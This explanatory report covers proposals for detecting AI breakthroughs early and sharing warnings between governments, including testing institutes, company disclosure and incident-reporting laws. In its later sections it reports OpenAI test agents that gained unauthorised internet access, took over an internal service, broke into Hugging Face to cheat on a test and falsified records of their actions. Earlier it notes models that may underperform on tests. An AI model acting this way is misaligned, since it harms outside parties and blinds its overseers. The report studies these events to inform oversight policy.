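# Early Identification of AI Breakthroughs and International Monitoring: Proposals for Managing Benefits and Risks

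## What early identification and shared monitoring of AI mean

Early identification of AI breakthroughs means noticing a major advance while there is still time to act on it. International monitoring means that countries watch for such advances together, or at least tell one another what they see. Proposals that combine the two vary widely, but they start from the same problem, which David Collingridge of the University of Aston described in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can change its course easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have invested in the technology and users depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

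Facial recognition is one of the cases Whittlestone and Clark (2021) have in mind in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Researchers had worked on the underlying techniques for well over a decade, much of it in public, but governments began to consider the consequences only after companies had started selling the systems.

In July 2026 the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, restated the problem for AI. It says that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that the chance to act may have passed before the evidence is firm. The report calls this an "evidence dilemma". The *International AI Safety Report*, an earlier assessment, used the same phrase and included the opposite danger, that measures introduced before there is clear evidence of a risk may work badly.

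Collingridge's remedy was to keep technologies flexible and decisions decentralised, so that people could learn from mistakes while they were still easy to correct. Monitoring schemes instead aim to give people enough knowledge to act earlier. They produce early warnings. An early warning is information that an important capability or danger is near, received while a response is still possible. The lead time is the interval between a usable warning and the event it warns of.

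### The basic terms

Transformative AI usually means AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Systems that took over most of the work of developing medicines, materials and machines would probably qualify, but software that drafts letters faster would not. The threshold varies between authors, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) already calls AI a transformative technology, comparing its range of uses to that of the steam engine and electricity. Because a change of that size becomes visible only when it has happened, monitoring schemes rely on indicators, which are measured quantities, such as test scores, that help people judge how close an advance is.

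A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. A hospital that adapts a finished model to its own records is not a frontier developer. Training requires compute, which means both the hardware and the calculations it performs. Engineers often count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days of running continuously. Few organisations can do this. In 2025, the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters and China held 15%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

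A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. An evaluator might give a model a copy of a company network with known weaknesses and record how far it breaks in. Other evaluations resemble exams. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best models now answer about 95% correctly, up from 36% in 2023. Scores that high make the test less useful, because it can barely distinguish a very capable model from a better one.

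For this reason, many researchers prefer to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. A model with a four-hour time horizon at a 50% success rate completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes. The UN panel cites a study in which the time horizon for certain software tasks doubled every four to seven months.

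A model has open weights when its developer publishes the parameters learned in training, so that anyone can run and modify it. A clinic can download such a model, adapt it to a local language and keep its patient records on its own machines. The developer cannot see how the clinic uses the model, or whether someone else has removed the safeguards to write malicious software. A monitoring scheme therefore needs to issue warnings before publication, because the developer cannot recall the model afterward.

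### Five steps from a sign to a response

A warning sign is useful only if someone detects and reports it, experts assess it jointly, and a person or body with authority responds. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for the United States, divides the work similarly among "finders", who discover a capability that could serve both attack and defence, a "coordinator", who collects and sorts the reports, and "defenders", who act on them. The proposal is modelled on how security researchers privately disclose software flaws so that they can be fixed before criminals learn of them. Assessment is harder between countries because several governments have to trust it.

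In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer gives a new, unreleased model to its research staff in March. The previous model could handle research tasks that take a skilled person about a day. Within two weeks, the new one completes several projects that would each have taken a researcher a week. Research ability deserves particular attention because a model that has it can help build its successor. Chan, Winter and colleagues think this could compress years of progress into months or less (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

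The sign would not have appeared if the staff had kept giving the model day-long tasks. The model would have done them well, and nobody would have learned that it could do more. Some models can also recognise a test, and the UN panel considers it possible that a model will underperform on one, whether or not a person has instructed it to. If a capability goes undetected for either reason, the later steps cannot begin, and the outside world learns of the capability from its effects.

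Signs of a breakthrough still have to be detected, and people can look at one and miss it. A team leader who gets a week's work back in two days may be pleased and not ask why. Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which gathers information to reduce uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time. A handful of finished projects proves little until someone compares them with the previous model's record on similar work. People also see only a small part of what AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) do inside these companies. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from Anthropic's disclosures that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and staff review about 50. Those monitors look for harmful behaviour rather than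 leaps in ability, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much would escape notice. If detection fails, the company does not know how capable its model is, and may give it work and permissions that it would otherwise have withheld.

Even if a company's head of research notices a breakthrough, she may have no duty to tell anyone outside. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover such use or do not specify which indicators a company must report. She also has reasons to keep quiet, such as the fear that a government office will leak trade secrets. If she does, only the company has time to prepare.

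If she reports, officials must decide how seriously to take her claim, which is difficult because companies choose their own measures. Anthropic publishes the share of its AI research that its model "leads" (26% in August 2026), while OpenAI publishes the amount of agent work its research organisation uses for each day of human labour (5.7 workdays), and no one can convert one figure into the other. Joint assessors would want to repeat the tests and try other companies' models of similar scale to learn whether the ability is already common. Without an assessment that several governments accept, one government may dismiss the report as marketing while another sees it as a bid for military advantage. The second interpretation is more dangerous because, as Chan and colleagues warn, a state that expects a rival to turn a modest lead into a decisive one may threaten or take pre-emptive action.

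The last step, getting information to people who can use it, fails less visibly. Whittlestone and Clark describe a government that pays for a measuring body which "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government", so its good information reaches nobody who can act on it. Sometimes it is unclear who should receive the information. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found in 2024 that US agencies had reasonably clear responsibility for biological and cyber threats, but less clear responsibility for models that act autonomously or deceive people. In the invented case, the warning would have no effect even though it was accurate and well documented.

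Even when every step works, the process takes time. If detection, reporting, assessment and decision take a month each, and the time horizon doubles every four months, then by the time officials decide what to do about models that can manage week-long projects, the newest models can manage two-week projects. If it doubles every seven months instead, they can manage projects of about a week and a half. These numbers are illustrative, but this kind of delay is why Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses in advance and activate them as the evidence comes in.

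### What to watch

The invented case is about a capability. Capabilities are the most direct thing to watch because they are what people hope for or fear. They are also hard to observe from outside, because tests become less useful over time, models may have memorised published answers, and the developer decides who gets access before release.

Many proposals therefore look at inputs, such as compute, data, money and skilled staff, which are easier to count and come earlier. Whittlestone and Clark point out that for language models, training compute is directly related to the potential for later benefit and harm, so a government that knows where large amounts of compute are in use has some idea of who will soon have a powerful system. The weakness of this approach is that it can miss improvements in software. If the company in the invented case owed its leap to a better training method, an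 observer of its data centres would have seen the same chips drawing the same power.

Incidents are events in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its operators authorised. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorised internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An incident is harder to dismiss than a test score because something has actually happened, but for the same reason the evidence comes late. It can warn of something worse only if the first event is small enough to survive and somebody discloses it. A model that does excellent research without misbehaving also produces no incident.

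### What to do with a warning

The mildest response is further study, in which officials order more tests, compare models and ask which hospitals, banks or power grids a new capability might affect. This guards against false alarms but uses up lead time.

An alert warns those who may need to act, such as power grid operators or other governments. Each additional government that receives it can protect its own people, but also makes a leak more likely. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* gives defenders time by limiting who is told. Its scheme works only if hostile actors either do not know that the capability exists or cannot obtain a system that has it. The proposal does foresee passing information to other governments, and mentions both close intelligence partners and wider non-proliferation bodies. Any international scheme has to decide how widely to share alerts.

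To restrict AI, a developer can limit who uses a model or pause its development. A government can make continued work depend on safeguards or, as Chan and colleagues suggest considering, cap how far capabilities may rise within a given period. Slowing development also delays useful results. Chan and colleagues note, too, that a government might use badly drafted rules to slow every company except a favoured one.

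Early notice helps people prepare to use the benefits of an AI breakthrough as well as manage its risks, but preparing for the benefits gets less attention than it should. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a hypothetical case in which a company finds, partway through training, that its model can discover and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The company reports this, and federal agencies use the model to find and repair the weaknesses. When an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve almost nothing. The example should be treated with caution because everything in it goes right, but the same reasoning applies to the research model. A health ministry that knew in March what the model could do might arrange computing time and laboratory capacity for work on neglected diseases before the model reached the market.

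### The main positions

Some writers, including Whittlestone and Clark, want governments to measure AI progress themselves, because officials without their own information will keep being surprised. Others argue that companies hold the decisive evidence and that the law should require them to report it in a standard form. Supporters of a shared scientific assessment want a body that governments in every region can trust to assess the evidence without recommending policy. A more modest proposal is an agreed channel for governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents, on the ground that even rivals gain from avoiding misunderstandings. Advocates of international limits reply that a warning achieves little unless states have agreed beforehand at what point to slow down or stop, and can check that others do so. Defenders of national freedom oppose all such control, arguing that it would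 delay benefits and concentrate power, and that each country does better to adapt as the technology develops. Those who put access first want any scheme to give countries that can neither build nor inspect the leading systems a share of the benefits and the means to use them.

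## The case for governments measuring AI progress themselves

Governments use inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads. Whittlestone and Clark argued in 2021 that governments had no comparable measurements for AI. When ministers wanted to know how the technology was advancing, they convened a group of experts, which takes time and works best if somebody already knows what to ask. AI researchers post many of their papers openly, compare their systems on shared tests and often state how much compute they used. But governments did not collect this information systematically, so new capabilities kept catching them off guard.

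When they wrote this, Whittlestone was at the University of Cambridge and Clark was at Anthropic, a company that such a scheme would monitor. They nevertheless wanted governments to set the questions and keep the core data and tools, hiring universities or firms only for parts of the work. They argued that officials who do the measuring themselves are more likely to produce figures that other officials can use. A government that employs such people can also ask them for advice on other fast-moving technologies.

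### What they wanted governments to measure

Whittlestone and Clark's longest example is the testing of facial analysis and recognition systems already in use. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and found that performance varied with a person's gender and skin type. IBM updated its system in response. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems, found significant differences between demographic groups and published 1,200 pages of technical analysis. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run tests like these continuously. Companies keep updating their products, so a system that passes a test may fail it after an update.

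Governments can also measure research that has not yet become a product. Counting papers shows which fields attract attention (computer vision made up almost 32% of AI preprints in 2020), and scores on shared tests show how fast a field is improving. Comparing two measures is often more useful. ImageNet, for instance, is a standard collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition, and researchers have made harder versions with confusing photographs, cartoons and sculptures. If scores rise on the original but not on the harder versions, the systems are becoming more capable but not more dependable. Similarly, a government that saw AI improving faster at attacking computers than at defending them could move research money towards defence.

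Some fields, such as robotics, have no good test of progress. Robots are hard to compare because laboratories differ, hardware breaks and experiments are expensive. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon held an annual competition in which robots picked items from shelves and stowed them. Whittlestone and Clark understand that Amazon ended it because progress had disappointed the company. A government has reasons to continue such a contest that a retailer lacks, because better robots would affect jobs and military power.

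They expected governments to use the results in six ways. Regulators could check whether products comply with the rules and publish rankings similar to the energy labels on refrigerators. Public measures would also give impact assessments a common standard, so that companies could not simply assess themselves. Governments could also use the results to compare countries' strengths, direct research funds and provide early warning.

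The early warnings were meant to cover opportunities as well as risks. Britain's National Health Service holds data that could help train diagnostic systems. If officials followed progress in medical AI, they could see which data would help most, release it with privacy safeguards and hold a competition to build something useful. Whittlestone and Clark also thought some progress was predictable. Researchers had published "scaling laws", which relate a model's size, data and compute to its performance and so give a rough idea of how systems that nobody has built yet will perform. A scaling law can predict that a larger model will make fewer errors on average, but not whether it will have a specific ability, such as breaking into a bank's computers.

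Whittlestone and Clark gave no total cost for the scheme. The cheapest version would pay teams in existing agencies to take on extra projects, and the most ambitious would create a new department. They recommended starting with small pilots, each answering a question that a particular part of government has asked. They predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the lack of scrutiny, politicians taken by surprise would make hurried laws, and private interests would pay for measurements that suited them.

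### Choosing what to watch

A government that followed this advice could soon have hundreds of figures and little idea which of them mattered. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a way to choose, using warning signs named after the birds that coal miners took underground to detect bad air. Earlier forecasters had mostly surveyed experts about when a major advance would arrive. The experts disagreed widely, and the surveys could not show why or what to watch for in the meantime.

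The method begins with an event that somebody wants to anticipate, such as AI that can manipulate voters cheaply. Researchers first interview people who know what currently prevents it. For voter manipulation, managers of online political campaigns might report that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Better command of language would solve that problem, so the researchers ask specialists in language and machine learning which advances it would require, and each advance becomes a milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people only about what they know. A machine learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods she uses every day, but has no special insight into the path to human-level AI.

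The specialists then draw a causal map, in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first allows progress on the second. They can draw maps individually and merge them after discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree. Finally, they identify the canaries, which are milestones with many outgoing arrows and bottlenecks, meaning milestones on the only route to something important. In the voter example, Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that one canary might be sentiment analysis, the ability to tell from a text how its writer feels.

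They hoped that canaries would also give the public a say. Citizens cannot debate every development in AI, but a panel of people likely to feel the effects of one could discuss it while they could still influence it.

### The first trial

In *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop paper, Cremer and Whittlestone tried part of the method on a larger event. They asked what would have to happen before AI could match an average adult on the mental abilities that economically useful work requires. They interviewed 25 people: nine machine learning specialists, five computer scientists specialising in AI, three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, and one person each from animal cognition, neuroscience, neuroinformatics and engineering. Their questions included what deep learning (training many-layered neural networks, the basis of most current AI) would never be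 able to do, and which of its limits other people seemed to overlook.

The answers produced 34 milestones, ranging from grammar to conscious perception. The two authors then drew the causal map themselves, although the method calls for convening experts to do it. They found three candidate canaries. The first is the ability to form abstract representations whose parts a system can separate, label and recombine, as a person can put any name into the sentence "X is taller than Y". The second is flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge in a form that the system can retrieve and revise in new situations. The third is positing unobservables, or reasoning about things that do not appear directly in the data, such as another person's intentions.

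A small part of the map looks like this, with each arrow meaning "helps to make possible":

- abstract representations → grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation, flexible memory
- flexible memory → reinterpreting old data, learning from changing data, continual learning, analogy, acting where rewards come late
- concept formation → positing unobservables → causal reasoning

The arrows are there because a system cannot reinterpret old data unless it can retrieve and alter what it has stored. It also has to remember an action to learn anything from a reward that arrives long afterward.

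Cremer and Whittlestone call their results preliminary because no group of experts had checked the map. A poorly understood milestone may turn out to be several, and a newly discovered link between milestones can turn an ordinary one into a canary. A wrong map could draw attention to the wrong research, and a good one might speed up AI by showing researchers what to work on next. The method also assumes a delay between a canary and the developments it warns of, and that delay may be short. They still prefer a map to relying on each scholar's private guess, and they accept watching a few false canaries to avoid missing a real one.

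The list includes no test for any milestone, so deciding which ones AI has since passed takes some judgement. Ordinary chatbots can handle grammar, reading comprehension and questions about images, so those three are no longer in serious doubt. Mathematical reasoning, which the list defines as developing and searching for proofs and following logical deductions, is not in serious doubt either. Flexible memory is harder to judge. AI agents can save notes during one task and use them in another, which roughly fits the definition, but someone could fairly object that the underlying model has learned nothing. There is no agreed test for conscious perception.

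This record is a problem for the method. The map places abstract representations before grammar and mathematics, so either language models acquired that ability first and nobody raised an alarm, or they did not need it and the map's arrows were wrong. To find out, researchers would have to look inside the models and agree on what such a representation looks like there, whereas anyone can see that a chatbot writes grammatical sentences. A canary is of little use if it is harder to observe than the development it warns of. Looking for milestones that unlock others is still a reasonable idea, but each milestone needs a test and a pass mark before monitoring begins.

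### What public institutes do now

The UK government set up the first public institute for testing advanced AI, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. By the end of 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 leading models, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, and had shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) was its first public account of how the models were changing. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the report's main subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence.

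The AI Security Institute (AISI) monitors AI progress by repeating its cyber tests on successive models. It gives each model a set of hacking tasks of different lengths and records how long a task the model can complete without help. In 2026 it reported that this length had been doubling every few months, that the doubling had become faster, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. It also runs simulated attacks in which a model must complete many steps in sequence. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of them from beginning to end. Results from a series of models help ministers estimate how soon to expect the next advance, which they could not do from a single result.

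Governments have put in place much of what Whittlestone and Clark proposed, including regular capability tests, in-house experts and published trends. Institutes in several countries also compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. But the British institute has concentrated on security, and in February 2025 it changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" to reflect that focus. The government's list of what the Trends Report covers omits fairness, the subject of Whittlestone and Clark's longest example. It also omits the search for opportunities, such as useful medical data, which was supposed to be half of early warning.

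### Budgets and powers

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. (NIST's web page on its AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017, revised September 2026), uses the US government's new name for the field, which does not imply that a system surpasses humans.) Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reports in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that CAISI has about $15 million this year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It puts AISI's funding at almost six times as much and its staff at more than three times as many. If that comparison uses the $15 million figure, AISI has a little under $90 million.

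FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress has given CAISI $10 million a year for three years running. A House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount, saying nobody could yet know exactly what it would need.

Neither institute has regulatory powers, but AISI has more influence within its government. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and since July 2026 it has belonged to the prime minister's own department. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. When the government imposed export controls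 on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI appears to have tested one of them only days before Anthropic took it offline. Transformer reports that those tests had little influence on the decision, and that it resulted from a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

Whittlestone and Clark foresaw that a measuring body might be poorly connected to the rest of government, but they did not consider that a government might silence one. They wanted governments to do the work themselves partly because think tanks and companies may drop a project, whereas a government function with a legal mandate should last. CAISI's responsibilities have no such basis in law. The House bill would provide one, which would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself oblige anyone to act on its findings.

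### What monitoring still lacks

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that more institutions should be able to test influential forecasts, including universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships, so that the work can continue if one of them runs into trouble. The review is about artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

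Sarma and colleagues find that forecasters still lack a continuous view of what the newest models can do, tests that stay difficult and resist gaming, and a record of past forecasts with known outcomes. They warn that if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, yearly assessments will come too slowly to inform decisions. AISI took two years to publish its first Trends Report, though it now also publishes results for individual models.

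Under the proposed alternative to yearly reports, analysts would follow several indicators at once, update their view whenever new evidence arrived, and look for sudden breaks as well as extending trends. Suitable indicators include time horizons, scores on tests that outsiders never see, and AI researchers' own accounts of how much the systems help them. None is reliable alone, so the analysts would look for agreement among them. To keep the tests useful, evaluators could replace the questions every month or generate new ones each time a model takes the test.

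Sarma and colleagues also want governments to decide in advance which observations should make them reconsider their plans. Their examples include an AI system that can complete several-week software projects without help, and AI systems taking over more than half of AI research. Unlike the canaries of 2020, these triggers have at least a rough threshold and an agreed consequence, which is to review any plan that assumed slow progress. However, AI companies hold most of the information needed for the second trigger.

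### Skill and access

The institutes have hired some people who can test advanced AI models, although sceptics doubt that officials can do this work. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that people with these skills could easily earn more in private companies, FedScoop reports. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led work on model alignment at OpenAI. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes AISI's staff as experts with direct experience of the most advanced AI, but Beaumont is the institute's director and so not a neutral judge.

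The companies' own documents are better evidence. Those that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, as Transformer points out. They list none from CAISI. CAISI is reputed to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, so money and working relationships probably matter as well as skill. The shortage may be worse among the people who receive the results. The Mythos decision suggests that a competent test achieves little when decision-makers have no duty to consider it.

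The harder objection is that government testers see a model too late. Whittlestone and Clark's plan was open to this objection because it limited officials to examining what an ordinary customer could buy, though it allowed that companies might share confidential information about security threats. A government following that rule would have learned nothing in March about the unreleased research model in the hypothetical case.

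The institutes have since gone further than the plan. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. AISI has similar access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

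That answers the objection for public launches. But a company may use a model in its own research for weeks or months before launching it, and the company chooses when to give testers access. Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model it uses only internally, or to reveal that the model exists.

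## The case for making AI companies report what they find

A government that cannot order a company to reveal its newest model has to rely on what the company volunteers. Chan and colleagues want to require companies to disclose. Because companies use their newest systems internally first, most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is held by a few firms. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, add that a company's internal systems are usually more capable than those it sells, and may have fewer safeguards. If AI accelerates research, that gap may widen, and a government that studies only the products on sale will fall further behind.

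Chan's 21 co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so the principle of reporting has support from people at two of the companies that would have to do it. Clark also argued in 2021 that governments should measure AI progress themselves. The details are harder to agree on, because competitors could learn how a company works from some of the figures.

### What companies would disclose

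Some of the figures would help outsiders judge how likely an intelligence explosion is. Even if AI agents could do the work of a great many researchers, progress might stall if experiments used up the available compute, useful data ran out, some tasks were hard to automate, or training a model still took three months. The limited data available suggest that better software could not set off an explosion by itself if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. It might, however, if small experiments show what will work in large models. Outsiders cannot settle this question alone because companies know far more than anyone else about how large their experiments need to be.

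Chan and colleagues therefore want to know how each company divides its research spending among staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running the AI systems that do research. Economists need the same figures to estimate whether extra research effort yields enough to keep progress accelerating.

Other figures would show whether an explosion had begun, including the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and how fast training methods become more efficient. Some companies already publish numbers of this kind, but even one company's measures can suggest different levels of automation. Besides the 26% of AI research that its model leads, Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026. A minister who saw only the code figure would think that automation was nearly complete, though the research figure suggests that it has some way to go. Google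 has said that it uses AI to different degrees in almost all coding, technical design and research planning. Nobody could tell from that description whether use had doubled in a year. A standard form would require every company to report the same quantities, defined in the same way.

The remaining disclosures concern oversight. Companies would report how they decide to expand their internal use of AI systems, where those systems influence important research decisions, who supervises them, and what incidents have occurred. Even a company that has automated only a modest share of its research could worry officials if nobody checked the automated work.

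Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest requirements only to companies whose systems lead in research ability or pass a set threshold for it. They do not specify the threshold. They also want governments to fund independent measurement and share the reports with auditors, so that officials would not have to rely on unverified company figures.

### How a report would travel

Regular figures reveal a trend, but a newly discovered and dangerous ability needs to be reported faster. The 2024 American plan for coordinated disclosure offers a way to do this, with roles for finders, a coordinator and defenders. A finder might be a company's own tester, an outside evaluator under contract, a government scientist or an independent researcher who tries a model after release. All of them would report to the developer and to a single government office. Finders would then not need to know which agency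 is responsible, and companies would not have to deal with a dozen agencies separately.

The office would sort the reports and send each serious one to the agency that leads on that danger. That agency would then convene a working group, whose defenders could come from outside government, including from rival AI companies, cloud computing providers and firms that make DNA to order. The plan cites a 2022 US cyber security law as an example for deadlines. The law gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report an incident.

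Suppose an evaluator under contract finds that an unreleased model gives novices real help with one step in making a biological weapon. She fills in a standard form that describes the test and the result but leaves out the dangerous instructions. Her electronic signature identifies her as a known expert, so her report goes to the front of the queue. The coordinator's staff confirm that it belongs under biology and send it to a group possibly led by the Department of Health and Human Services. Government evaluators repeat the test. They also test other companies' models, because holding back one model achieves little if others offer the same help. Meanwhile, the developer strengthens its safeguards, and DNA synthesis firms screen orders more carefully. The public learns of the model's ability only after defenders have had time to prepare.

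The research model in the earlier hypothetical case, which began completing week-long projects in March, would be harder to assign to an agency because it threatens no particular sector. Chan and colleagues consider this kind of report the most important. Under the plan, the coordinator would keep the case until it found a suitable agency. The designers imagined the coordinator as a small office of 15 people with about $8 million a year, handling between 100 and 1,000 reports.

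### The Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI's agents carried out to cheat on a cyber security test, shows how warning signs are passed on when no such system exists. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report with dates for what its staff had noticed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, examines what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Two of the investigators were from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit, so the dates for what its staff noticed rest largely on the company's word.

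| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents probing its research network; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
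| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network |
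| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI's staff therefore saw three signs before the break-in began on 11 July, the first about 46 days ahead, the second 14 days and the third 6 days. About 55 days passed between the first sighting and the day OpenAI understood what its agents had done. Hugging Face learned who was behind the break-in nine days after it began. By then it had stopped the attack itself, two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal. It had also told the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face found and announced the breach before OpenAI knew of its own involvement.

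People and monitoring tools at OpenAI noticed the agents several times, so detection worked at least in part, but assessment failed. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The May sighting came weeks before the tests that ended in the breach.

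A legal duty to report might have helped, depending on its deadline and what triggered it. If the deadline had run from the alert on 27 June, a 72-hour limit would have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. A 15-day limit would have let the company wait until 12 July, when the attack was under way. But on 27 June the staff on call did not think the matter serious enough to stop the test, so a law that covered only incidents the company judged serious would probably have produced no report. The law would have had to cover events that staff could observe without knowing what they meant, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission.

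An outside office might also have seen a pattern. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. One strange event in one company's tests is easy to explain away, but three reports of the same kind of event would have been a reason to check every AI company's test environments, provided that all three companies had noticed their own breakouts.

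### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and Arnold and Llerena find that the three laws define the term identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

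That category can include a model in purely internal use. Even so, Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the Hugging Face breach would qualify. They thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be hardest to establish, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. It was also unclear whether the agents had hidden anything. In August METR reported that agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records examined contained small falsifications. This evidence strengthened the case for deception, but it came only after investigators had spent days inside the company. Arnold and Llerena object that the laws require a company to report only if a model deceived someone, when officials need the report to find out whether it did.

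California gives companies 15 days to file a report. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's emergency services office said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The legislator who chaired the hearing said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. OpenAI opposed that bill but now wants California to strengthen the law that followed.

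California also has a separate process for reporting on models that developers use internally. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page on the website of the state's emergency services office (Cal OES), explains how developers submit periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from these models. This is close to what Chan and colleagues want, except that developers submit summaries of their own assessments rather than a set of standard figures.

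New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting limit, shorter than California's. Arnold and Llerena's main worry in Illinois is what happens to the information afterwards. They criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use, because the federal government is better placed than a state agency to act on a national security threat.

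The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to file a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. It is less certain that the Act covers internal use, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The model that played the largest part in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a company in the same position could argue that the Act did not apply.

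The United States has no federal reporting duty of this kind. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report some test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The White House has since drafted a framework for the most powerful models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials showed companies the final text in early August without letting them copy it, and that the text included no process for public incident reporting. The White House Accord that followed in September is voluntary. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill that would introduce government-accredited auditors and a new federal post overseeing AI security, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Lieu's office.

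Several agencies share oversight of AI in China, and seven of them jointly issued the 2023 rules on generative AI. Those rules exempt systems that a company develops and uses but does not offer to the public. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents require network operators to report a major incident within hours, but these rules were designed for damage to networks, which a leap in a model's research ability does not cause.

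### Evaluators inside the companies

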